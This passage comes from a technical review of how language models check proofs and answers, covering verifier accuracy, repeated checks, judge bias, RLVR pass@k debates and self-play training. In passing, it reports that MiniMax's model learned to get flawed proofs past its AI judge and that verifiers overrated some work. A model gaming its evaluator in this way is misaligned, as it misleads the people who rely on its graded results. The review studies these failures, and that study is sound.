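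Abbasloo and Cheng had more success with a method called Self-Disagreement. The model answers a question, writes the strongest case it can against its own answer, judges that case and answers again. It earns rewards for a correct first answer, a correct judgment and a correct final answer. It loses points for abandoning a correct answer or for keeping a wrong one despite a valid objection.

After this training, the Qwen model kept right answers 78.0% of the time and accepted valid objections 73.4% of the time. It changed its answers less often than the original model and so missed some corrections, but it was better at judging when to change them. The original model was still worse at this when the researchers pushed it to change its answers equally rarely.

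SCoRe's instruction to look again never included an argument for a wrong answer. A model may therefore check its work well in the situation it was trained for but badly in one that a person would consider similar.

### What people still supplied

All these systems depended on human contributions in training, though to different degrees:

| Experiment | Problems | Standard for the reward |
|---|---|---|
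| Kumar and colleagues | Existing mathematics and programming tasks | Answer keys and program tests |
| Shao and colleagues | 17,503 contest problems | A written rubric and expert scores, later automatic labels |
| Chen and colleagues | An existing set of mathematics problems | Reference answers |
| MiniMax | Public Olympiad-style problems with human solutions | Outside AI models, partly guided by grading schemes based on human examples |

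People also chose the weights in each reward. In the terms of the original claim, these systems stayed within human limits on the problem and the reward. (Some later systems write their own training problems, which removes one of these contributions.)

Defenders of the claim can fairly say that the models learned what counts as a good proof from people, but as Turing pointed out, people learn from teachers too. DeepSeek's verifier had no reference solutions, and in the last two rounds of training no person told it which new proofs were correct. If a model could only repeat verdicts that people had given it, the training should have stalled or gone wrong then. Instead, the finished model produced proofs that experts accepted. This is good evidence that a model can learn to validate reasoning it has not seen before, at least at the level of mathematics contests.

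These experiments support a weaker version of Kambhampati's advice to let outside checkers decide. An outside check is still needed to establish how far a trained verifier can be trusted, even if it no longer has to examine every proof. MiniMax used an independent scorer to measure how often its model fooled the judge, and the official grades showed that Nemotron's verifiers had overrated its work on two problems.

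Contest problems also differ from research problems in that the people who set them know that a solution exists and is short enough for a contestant to write out in a few hours. A verifier that has learned from contest proofs may have learned what contest solutions look like as well as what makes an argument valid, and it is impossible to tell from good contest scores how much it relies on each.

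## How accurate separate verifier models are

One model can check answers written by another. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained one model to solve problems and another to judge the solutions, using only whether the final answers were right. The solver wrote 100 solutions to each problem and the verifier chose among them, which helped about as much as making the solver 30 times larger. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. A verifier trained on those judgements was better at picking out right solutions than one trained only on final answers. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues trained a critic model to comment on computer code. People who worked with the critic caught more bugs than people working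 alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic did by itself.

Developers now often skip the special training and simply ask a general-purpose model for a verdict. Most recent measurements test verdicts of this kind.

### Verifier gain

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 open models solve problems and judge one another's answers. The models had from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The nine benchmarks ranged from Sudoku and matrix multiplication to competition mathematics, science questions and general knowledge. Every problem had an answer that a program could check, so the researchers knew which verdicts were right.

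A verifier can be fairly accurate and still useless. GPT-4's verdicts on map colourings, for example, were correct 72% of the time, although its approvals meant nothing. Lu and colleagues therefore measured verifier gain:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all the solver's answers that are right

Suppose a solver gets 50 of 100 problems right, and the verifier accepts 40 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. Then 80% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 30 percentage points over the solver alone. A verifier that accepts every answer, or accepts answers at random, has an average gain of zero.

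The formula is meant to predict how much a solver would improve if it kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer. Lu and colleagues tested it on 144 solver-verifier pairs, with up to ten attempts per problem. The predicted and actual gains were closely correlated, so the formula is good for comparing verifiers.

The accuracy of accepted answers can exaggerate the improvement, though. Suppose that half of the 100 problems are easy, and the solver gets 90% of those right but only 10% of the hard ones. The verifier still accepts 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones, but most of those 50 answers are to easy problems. If the solver retries every problem until the verifier accepts an answer, about 97% of its answers to the easy problems will be right, but only 31% of its answers to the hard ones. The average is 64%, so the real gain is 14 points instead of 30.

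### Judging relatives and strangers

Lu and colleagues compared how models judge their own answers, answers from others in their family (such as a larger and a smaller Llama), and answers from a different family. Models gained least from judging themselves and most from judging other families. Better solvers gave more accurate verdicts overall, but they were also more likely to accept a wrong answer from themselves or their own family. Reasoning training made the Qwen models worse at catching their own mistakes and better at catching other families' mistakes.

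The researchers also measured how similar two models' solutions were in content. The more similar the solutions were, the more often one model accepted the other's wrong answers, even when the models came from different families.

Lu and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards familiar reasoning, which they compare to people's tendency to judge themselves too kindly. It may instead happen because a model that checks an answer by solving the problem again will often repeat its original mistake and approve the same wrong answer. Either way, a model's approval of its own answer adds little evidence that the answer is right. But the sceptics' claim is about AI in general, not just self-verification, and if one company's model can catch another's mistakes, a person doesn't have to.

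The small gains from self-verification are also hard to interpret, because newer models recheck their work without being told to. Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. A model that has already corrected every mistake it can find will gain little from a further check. A gain near zero could therefore mean that a model is bad at checking or that it has already checked well. Counting phrases can't distinguish the two, since a model can write "let me check" and then check badly.

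Mathematics and logic puzzles produced larger gains than questions of fact. This makes sense, because a finished Sudoku can be compared with the rules, while confirming that Canberra is the capital of Australia takes the same knowledge as naming it. (Lu and colleagues write that there is no such shortcut for checking a matrix product. Freivalds' test is one, though a model would have to think of using it.)

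### Proofs that experts have judged

None of those benchmarks required a written proof. Kong and colleagues, whose experiment on rewarding a verifier's explanations came up earlier, also built a test called VerifierBench as part of AdvancedMathBench. It contains 888 proofs that models wrote for undergraduate and doctoral-level problems. Experts with PhD-level training in mathematics decided whether each proof was valid, located its errors and separated fatal ones from those that a small correction would fix. Eleven models then judged the same proofs, with these results for five of them:

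| Model | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Invalid proofs rejected (%) | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reasons (%) | Balanced score, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 | 64.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 51.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 38.7 | 32.0 | 47.9 |

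The balanced score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates, so it is low if either rate is low. DeepSeek scored highest, at 65.1, when both the verdict and the reasons had to be right. GPT-5.5 led with 76.0 on verdicts alone.

When GPT-5.5 correctly rejected a proof, its reasons were poor about a quarter of the time. Anyone who used those criticisms to repair the proofs would often have worked on the wrong step. The meta-verifier that graded the reasons agreed with experts 96.7% of the time.

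GPT-5.5 judged proofs strictly, while Claude Opus 4.8 judged them leniently. Kong and colleagues reviewed GPT-5.5's mistakes and found that it had rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it treated a harmless omission or choice of notation as a real error. It had also accepted 112 invalid proofs. Two thirds of these contained faulty reasoning, such as an unjustified leap or a false claim, and most of the rest had structural faults, such as an incomplete argument.

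GPT-5.5 was also the best at writing proofs, but that did not make it the best judge. On 31 problems used in both the writing and the judging tests, models that wrote better proofs were usually better at rejecting invalid proofs, but they also tended to reject more valid ones.

These rates probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary proofs. While building the test, the team ran an automatic verifier several times on each proof and kept the proofs on which its verdicts varied. The test therefore consists largely of borderline cases, but those are the most relevant ones for a claim about the limits of reasoning.

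### What an accepted proof is worth

If GPT-5.5 judges 1,000 proofs at its VerifierBench rates and half of them are valid, it will accept about 395 of the 500 valid proofs and 133 of the 500 invalid ones, so 75% of the accepted proofs will be valid. If only 100 are valid, it will accept 79 of those and 240 of the 900 invalid ones, so just 25% of the accepted proofs will be valid. The verifier gain, which is the increase in the percentage of valid proofs, falls from 25 points to 15 even though the verifier's error rates are the same.

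| Valid proofs among those submitted | Valid proofs among those GPT-5.5 accepts | Valid proofs among those Claude Opus 4.8 accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 61% |
| 10% | 25% | 15% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 1.5% |

The bottom row is the most relevant to hard open problems, where nearly all attempts fail. Kambhampati's planning systems avoid this difficulty by using sound verifiers, but no sound verifier exists for proofs written in ordinary language.

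Even so, a weak verifier can save people a lot of work. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, count how many accepted proofs an expert has to read for each valid one. If a share p of the proofs is valid, the number is

1 + (1 − p) × (false positive rate) ÷ (p × (1 − false negative rate))

At GPT-5.5's rates, an expert would have to read about 4 accepted proofs to find a valid one if a tenth of all the proofs are valid, and about 34 if one in a hundred is. Without the verifier, the expert would have to read about 10 in the first case and 100 in the second. But the verifier also rejects about a fifth of the valid proofs, so if there is only one, the expert may never see it.

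Stronger models have appeared since Kong and colleagues ran their test in July 2026. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on other collections of proofs. On about a thousand Olympiad proofs that people had graded, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 85.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.2%. Each score is the average of the share of valid proofs accepted and the share of invalid proofs rejected. On the equivalent measure in VerifierBench, GPT-5.5 scored 76.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 67.2%. The newer models are probably better judges, but the gap in scores doesn't measure how much better, because they judged different proofs.

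*SnapJudge* (2026), a paper mainly about detecting AI-written text, reports a small test of GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge of proofs from real research papers. The model scored the severity of faults in 17 proofs from withdrawn conference submissions in which reviewers had found a flaw, and in 13 that reviewers had called correct. It scored a flawed proof as worse than a correct one 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

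Even with better models, many of the proofs a verifier accepts can be invalid when valid proofs are rare. If only 10% of proofs were valid, a verifier that correctly classified 85% of valid proofs and 85% of invalid ones would still be wrong about 61% of the proofs it accepted. For 90% of the accepted proofs to be valid at the same base rate, a verifier that accepted 80% of valid proofs would have to accept fewer than 1% of invalid ones.

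### Requiring unanimous approval

Researchers try to reduce mistaken approvals by checking each proof several times and accepting it only if every check approves it, a method called pessimistic verification. DeepSeekMath-V2 used up to 64 checks per proof.

If GPT-5.5's verdicts were independent of each other, requiring eight unanimous checks would screen out almost all invalid proofs. An invalid proof has a 26.7% chance of passing one check, so its chance of passing all eight would be 0.267⁸, or about 1 in 39,000. But most valid proofs would also be rejected, because their chance of passing all eight would be only 0.789⁸, or 15%. If a tenth of the proofs were valid, over 99.8% of the accepted ones would be valid.

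Kong and colleagues tried eight checks with the verifier they had trained themselves, on 94 proofs that they had kept out of its training:

| | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Invalid proofs rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 81.4 | 77.0 |
| Eight unanimous checks, if errors were independent | 19 | Over 99.9 |
| Eight unanimous checks, as measured | 79.4 | 85.0 |

Unanimity helped the real verifier, but far less than the multiplication suggests. The verifier lost hardly any valid proofs, but it still accepted 15% of the invalid ones. If a tenth of the proofs were valid, the valid share of accepted proofs would rise only from 28% to 37%.

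The verifier misses some flaws almost every time, as NVIDIA's verifiers missed the invalid symmetry argument. Multiplying the probabilities would be accurate only if the verifier were equally likely to spot every flaw. It also overestimates how many valid proofs repeated checks would reject, because a proof that passes once will usually pass again.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) also reports that GPT-5.4 judges repeatedly accepted the same invalid research-level proofs, so the mistakes were not due to chance in a single run. Nie and colleagues mention an error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years. Human reviewers missed the error, and so did Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro in 12 rounds of review.

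The models in that last case came from two companies, and Lu and colleagues' results suggest that mixing model families should have helped, but it may help less with the strongest models. In *LeanPRM*, four leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI each labelled every step correctly in roughly 72% to 80% of 200 proofs. All four failed on the same 26 proofs, when fewer than one shared failure would be expected if their mistakes were unrelated.

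Part of this agreement comes from the labels. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had a model write each proof in words and in Lean at the same time, then marked a step as wrong if its Lean version failed and a second model attributed the failure to the mathematics. They also marked the last step of any unfinished proof as wrong, which a human reader might not do. They had Claude Opus 5 audit 60 steps marked as wrong in the two most common categories, and it judged 26 of them sound. So the models may have been right in some of the cases counted as shared failures.

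### Finding an error and confirming it

If repeating the same check has little effect, a verifier can also check smaller parts of the proof. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models check a whole proof, then each half and then each quarter, and reject it as soon as any check found an error. On 1,000 Olympiad solutions, this reduced the share of valid proofs that GPT-5-mini accepted from 91.7% to 85.0%. Its combined scores imply that the share of invalid proofs it rejected rose from about 66% to 82%. Majority voting made almost no difference, because a flawed proof still passes when only a few of the checks find the flaw.

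They then reread a sample of the valid proofs that the models had supposedly been wrong to reject:

| Model | Rejected proofs reread | Contained a critical error | Contained a minor error | Objection was nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

In many cases the stronger models had found real errors that the human graders had missed. Huang, Tang and colleagues had an interest in this conclusion and reread only one kind of disagreement, so the test's labels may contain other mistakes that make the models look more accurate than they are. Still, the models correctly rejected work that the human graders had wrongly accepted, so tests against human labels can exaggerate how often the best models reject good work.

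Nie and colleagues divide the work differently, with one model searching a proof for possible errors, first in the whole text and then in smaller parts. A second model decides whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. They reasoned that deciding whether a particular line divides by zero is much easier than finding a mistake in ten pages. They found that gpt-oss-120b was much better at judging specific suspected errors than whole proofs. Its chance of correctly ranking a bad case above a good one was 90% for suspected errors, compared with 68% for whole proofs.

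They then set each method to reject at most 5% of valid proofs, since a valid proof of an open problem is too valuable to discard. On research-level proofs, 16 votes on the whole proof rejected 35.9% of invalid proofs. The two-stage method rejected 58.0%, and further training of the second model raised this to 62.3%.

Results on Putnam competition problems looked even better, at 38.4%, 70.4% and 89.6%. But the valid proofs were official solutions and the invalid ones came from AI models, and part of the training data had a similar source. The trained model may therefore have learned to recognise AI writing as well as bad arguments. The improvement from training on research-level proofs, only four points, is a safer guide to what the model learned about mathematics.

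Nie and colleagues also used stronger models to run the method on 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. It found non-trivial mistakes in all 11, which human experts confirmed, though the main conclusions held after corrections. The method also caught the error in the Manin constant draft that had survived 12 rounds of review. In another trial, it approved proofs of three open statements related to the Langlands program, a set of conjectures connecting number theory with other fields, and experts later confirmed those proofs. The trials used no formal proof checker. The researchers chose which successes to describe, and they don't say how many false alarms the experts had to dismiss. Still, the results show that a model can check reasoning that nobody had settled beforehand and find faults that its human and AI reviewers had overlooked.

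If the difficulty is mainly in finding errors, models should do well on claims that are short and exact. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) provides some evidence for this. Five models tried to prove statements about pairs of computer programs and also judged the small logical claims their proofs depended on. Their verdicts on those claims matched an exact solver's 98.8% of the time, and GPT-6.1 Sol's matched 99.98% of the time, yet only 56% of the full proofs passed. The *Strict Step-Level Verification* paper also reports that an agent required to justify each step under strict rules found the fatal flaw in all ten invalid proofs and accepted eight of eleven valid ones. GPT-5.4 did much worse without those rules, although the test included only 21 proofs.

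### Judges that miss planted errors

Models might still be recognising what a good proof looks like rather than following the argument. One way to test this is to damage a correct proof while keeping its appearance. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors, such as a lemma used without justification, in solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They produced 48 solutions, and human experts marked each one out of 7.

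On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance, and large disagreements count more than small ones, two experts agreed with each other at 0.76. All fourteen models scored below 0.70, even when given a correct solution and the marking scheme. Without those aids, the best model reached 0.53. The experts had the marking scheme, so it is fairer to compare them with the models that were given the aids, and the best of those was not very far behind.

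The more worrying result is that the models tended to mark too generously. In single attempts with the solution and marking scheme, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-27B gave on average between 1.4 and 2.2 marks too many. Taking the most common mark from 16 attempts barely changed these averages. Errors seem to be hard to detect in a proof that looks correct, which is also how MiniMax's model came to get errors past its judge.

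### Favouritism and missing information

Judges may also prefer text they wrote themselves. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that models could tell their own text from other text and rated their own higher. This preference is hard to interpret when there is no right answer, because the model's own text may really be better. Lu and colleagues' measurements avoid that ambiguity because they use answers that are right or wrong regardless of who wrote them.

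Not every judge prefers its own output. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) compares one model's ratings of its own summaries with the ratings three other judges gave them. The model's ratings were within 1.5 points of theirs, and usually slightly lower. The experiment covered only one self-judging model and summaries of similar length, and could have missed a small bias.

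A capable judge model can still miss an error if it lacks the information needed to detect it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then replied that they did not contain enough information to answer. A judge given only this reply found no error in three separate runs. When also given the passages, it identified a price range per square foot in one of them.

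The three researchers, who work at the company Hosho, compared three judges on many such cases. Without the source material, the judges' accuracy averaged 57% to 59% across flawed and sound text, where guessing would score 50%. With it, their accuracy averaged 78% to 80%. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but the cheapest was more accurate with the source than the most expensive was without it. No human reader could have caught the error about the second floor from the reply alone either, so failures of this kind are weak evidence about the limits of machine reasoning. They matter because people often set up AI judges without the source material.

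Acting on such a judge's advice can make a model's output worse. In an experiment by Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, a model wrote text under a set of constraints and then revised it using comments from a judge that had seen neither the task nor the constraints. The share of constraints that the text satisfied fell from 84% to 70%. Comments from a judge that saw the user's request but not the constraints lowered the share nearly as much. The share rose to 87% when the researchers told the model to revise without comments, and to 90% when they gave it an exact list of the failed constraints.

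## Whether models can learn beyond their human examples

A model can also learn from its own verdicts by answering each question many times and training on the answers it judges best. If it improves, it does so without new human examples. But it also gets no other information from outside, so a sceptic can say that the training only brought out what the model already had.

### The no-new-information argument

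Information theory makes this objection precise with the data-processing inequality, which states that no calculation on a set of data can increase the information the data carry about something else. For example, editing a photograph cannot recover a number plate that the camera failed to record. A model's answers and its verdicts both come from the model, apart from some random choices, so training on them cannot add information about the world.

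Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) accept this in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* and argue that self-training still works because a model can contain knowledge that is hard to extract. The obstacle is computation, not a lack of information. Turing's remark about facts and their consequences makes much the same point. The billionth digit of π follows from a one-line definition, so calculating it adds no information in the technical sense, but nobody knows the digit until someone calculates it. The inequality prevents an isolated model from learning yesterday's weather, but it does not limit what the model can work out from the information it already has.

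Huang and colleagues propose a mechanism they call sharpening, which means training a model to more often produce the responses it rates highest. In the simplest version, the rating is the probability the model gives to the whole response. For example, a model might begin a solution with "Suppose" 60% of the time and "Let" 40% of the time. After "Suppose", three continuations are equally likely, so each complete solution has a probability of 20%. After "Let", the model continues the same way 90% of the time, so that solution has a probability of 36%. Choosing the most likely word at each step leads to "Suppose" and misses the most likely solution. It is easy to calculate the probability of any one long solution, but there are far too many possible solutions to compare.

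They sampled 50 responses to each question and kept the most likely one. Across seven models and six tasks, this often gave better answers than choosing the most likely word at each step, and training some of the models on the selected responses also improved them. But sharpening works only if the responses a model rates highly are good, so a model that is confidently wrong will become wrong more often. The simplest method also requires a model that already gives good responses reasonably often, though they prove that a method that explores unlikely responses can remove this requirement.

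### The generation-verification gap

Researchers can measure whether a model's judgement is good enough before training on it. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap as

gap = accuracy of the answers the model keeps after judging them − accuracy of all its answers

This is close to verifier gain, except that accuracy is calculated for each question separately and then averaged, so easy questions don't dominate.

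Self-training can help when the gap is positive. The model also has to give varied answers, because choosing among identical ones changes nothing, and training has to teach it to reproduce the chosen answers faithfully.

Song and colleagues had models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families give 128 answers to each question and judge each answer once. Two of the tasks gave very different results for the Qwen 2 models:

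| Parameters | Trivia answers right (%) | Trivia gap (points) | Sudokus solved (%) | Sudoku gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

The trivia gaps are near zero, which fits the smaller gains Lu and colleagues found on questions of fact. The Sudokus were only four by four, and a short program could check a finished grid instantly. But only the largest model could judge its own grids well enough to benefit, and its accuracy roughly tripled. GPT-4 also had trouble judging its own map colourings.

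On school mathematics problems, most methods of prompting models to judge their own answers helped the smallest models little or not at all. With the more reliable methods, larger models closed a larger share of the gap between their accuracy and a perfect score.

The improvement did not last when the team repeated the cycle of answering, judging and training with Qwen 1.5 models. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as quickly for the 72-billion-parameter model as for the 7-billion-parameter one. Some of the smaller models' first-round gain came from learning the required answer format. The sharpening account would predict this plateau, since a model that already gives the answers it rates highest has nothing more to learn from its ratings. The models' answers also became less varied. The models were right more often on a single attempt but solved fewer problems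 when given many.

### Many attempts at one problem

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an answer key or test program supplies a correct outside verdict on each attempt. Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether RLVR produces new reasoning or only makes existing reasoning more frequent. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) concludes that practice on hard problems does extend what a model can solve, but that the model may forget how to solve easier ones, which hides the gain.

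The argument depends on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 0.1% success rate has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts (1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴), even though it would look incapable in an ordinary test.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to compare models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original (base) models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained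 version when both had 128 attempts.

An example with two problems shows how this can happen. Suppose the base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 1% of the time, while the trained model solves A 90% of the time and B never. On single attempts, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 10.5%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, so it averages 96%, while the trained model averages 50% because it never solves B.

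A model given hundreds of attempts may also reach some right answers by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's successful solutions to the 25 hardest school problems it had solved, and found valid reasoning for 24 of them. On a competition set, they found valid reasoning for five of six problems, leaving aside one unclear case. They also found that the base model was already likely to produce the trained model's solutions, though this test covered only two problems. They concluded that the training they studied did not create new kinds of reasoning. By contrast, training a small model on solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 improved its results at every number of attempts.

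These results are strong, but the fact that the base model could already solve a problem means less than it seems to. A language model gives some probability to every possible token, so with enough attempts it would write any proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that their base models succeeded within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number. Someone then has to find the right answer among a thousand wrong ones, though, and a judge with GPT-5.5's error rates on proofs would also approve about 270 of the wrong ones.

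The distinction between new and more frequent reasoning also breaks down when a solution has many steps. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in 1,024 attempts. If training raises the success rate to 95% per step, the model will solve the problem 60% of the time, and it is fair to say that training has made an existing solution more frequent. But if a problem takes 40 such steps, the base model would solve it about once in a trillion attempts, and the trained model 13% of the time. Training has only made familiar steps more reliable, but the model now solves a problem that it would practically never have solved before.

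### Problems gained and lost

The best-known opposing result is ProRL, in which Liu and colleagues (2025) ran reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), they argue that long training can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model failed even when sampled many times. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, adds that ProRL kept expanding the range of problems the model could solve on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar kinds of task, but that the gains levelled off on others.

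Both sides can be right, because pass@k is an average over problems, and it can fall even as some problems become solvable. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that more questions lost a verified solution than gained one.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why losses are so common. In each round of training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model made eight attempts at every problem. If even one of the eight succeeds, the success rate is probably around 12.5%, which already makes at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) practically certain. Further training on that problem cannot raise its pass@256 and can only make the model's solutions more alike. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, single-attempt accuracy on two harder benchmarks barely moved, from 37.3%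 to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They then tracked the problems that the base model had failed 256 times. A noticeable share became solvable early in training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. Some of these changes must be chance, because a model with a 0.3% success rate will fail all 256 attempts almost half the time. A second experiment is more convincing. When Chen and colleagues trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Those attempts included no successes to reinforce, so the training presumably worked by making the observed wrong answers less likely and other answers more likely.

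Nguyen and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a network small enough for them to control everything it had learned. They trained it to recognise handwritten digits, some of which were rare in the training data, and then trained it further with reinforcement learning. Further training on the common digits, or on an even mixture, lowered its pass@k. Further training on the rare digits raised pass@k at first but later lowered it, because the network forgot the common ones. A network that began reinforcement learning with no earlier training showed no such decline.

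They found something similar in language models. When they mixed easy and hard problems, training mostly improved performance on the easy ones. The hard problems did the most to extend what the models could solve, but long training on them damaged performance elsewhere. This would explain the conflicting results of 2025. Gains show up in the total on unfamiliar kinds of puzzle because a model has little existing ability to lose there, while most of the negative results come from ordinary mathematics, where it has a lot to lose.

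*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, training unavoidably lowers a model's success rate on some problems. The proof assumes that the model draws on the same set of strategies for all problems, and that training only changes how often it uses each one. If algebra solves most problems and trial and error solves the rest, using algebra more often raises the average success rate but lowers it on the rest. The theorem applies once strategies have specialised in this way. Because it assumes that the model uses only strategies it already has, it can't show that training never produces a new one.

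If a model becomes able to solve problems it couldn't solve before, that counts against the claim that it cannot go past its human examples, even if it forgets how to solve others. The gains therefore matter more for this claim than the total number of problems it can solve, though a company would care if its model forgot more problems than it learned.

### Combining familiar skills

The example of the 40-step solution assumed that a model can combine reliable steps. Archer and Wiltsche expect models to fail at combining what they know in new ways. Several experiments test this by training a model on short combinations and then giving it longer ones.

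*Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems into chains. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the original problems scored 40.3% on chains of three. After training that included chains of two, it scored 69.4%. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), models trained on the number puzzle Countdown solved puzzles with more numbers than those in training, and used new arrangements of the arithmetic. They remained unreliable on some arrangements, even when these took no more steps than ones they could solve.

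*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. A model first learned from worked examples how to solve two kinds of algebra problem separately, then trained with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five such problems. It improved substantially if the worked examples had included chains of two, but otherwise it did not improve at all, even though it could solve each part.

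This partly supports the sceptics, since the model needed examples of combinations before it could learn to build others. But two-part examples were enough for it to learn five-part problems, so its abilities extended somewhat beyond its examples. Archer and Wiltsche's structural limit would have to lie further still.

### Systems that set their own problems

In the experiments so far, people supplied the problems. In self-play, a model also writes the problems, so in principle the supply never runs out. One copy or role proposes problems, another tries to solve them, and both learn from the results.

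In practice, progress tends to stop. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) describes a common pattern in which quick early gains are followed by collapse, as the proposer drifts towards trivial or impossible problems. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) found that a strict filter on which problems entered the training mattered most. Training stayed stable with the filter under every reward they tried, including one based only on whether the model's answers agreed with each other, but none of the rewards they tried kept it stable without the filter.

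*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a Python interpreter, which runs the code the model writes, as its outside check. It builds three types of task from a program, an input and an output. For a program that doubles a number and adds 3, the model may have to predict the output for the input 5, find an input that gives 13, or write the program from examples such as 5 → 13 and 1 → 5. The system runs each proposed program twice to check that it works and gives the same result both times. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, so harder tasks earn more, but the reward is zero if the solver always or never succeeds.

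The only human-supplied example was a program that returns its input unchanged. After training, Qwen models specialised in code improved their average score across programming and mathematics tests by 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics score rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although this training used only code tasks. Its overall average was 1.8 points above that of the best earlier model of its size, which had been trained on tens of thousands of human examples. On the kinds of task used in training, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 training steps, while the two larger ones were still improving.

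Much of this improvement may still be sharpening. With self-play, the general-purpose 7-billion-parameter base model improved by 7 points, to 46.8%, about the same as the 46.7% scored by Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version, which was trained by ordinary means. Reaching that level without human problems is impressive, but it doesn't show that self-play went beyond what the base model could be brought to do, and scores from single answers can't settle that. "Zero data" refers only to the problems and answers. The base models had already been trained on an enormous amount of human text.

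*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that trains a model without any outside check. One copy of the model, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions. Another copy, the Solver, answers each question ten times, and the system treats its most common answer as correct. The Challenger's reward is highest when half the answers match that one. The system keeps only the questions for which between three and seven of the ten answers match, then trains the Solver to give the most common answer.

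A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on mathematics tests rose from 42.6% to 49.1% over three rounds of training, then fell to 46.5% in the fourth. Training on human-labelled problems instead gave about the same improvement as the first three rounds. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after the first round.

The official answers became less accurate as the questions got harder. Taking GPT-4o's answers as correct, Huang and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. Even in the third round, the vote was much more accurate than a single answer, since no version of the Solver got more than 50.5% of the questions right. So the model had a positive generation-verification gap to learn from, but more than a third of the answers it was learning were wrong. By contrast, DeepSeek's automatic labels for proofs came from a verifier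 that had first learned from experts.

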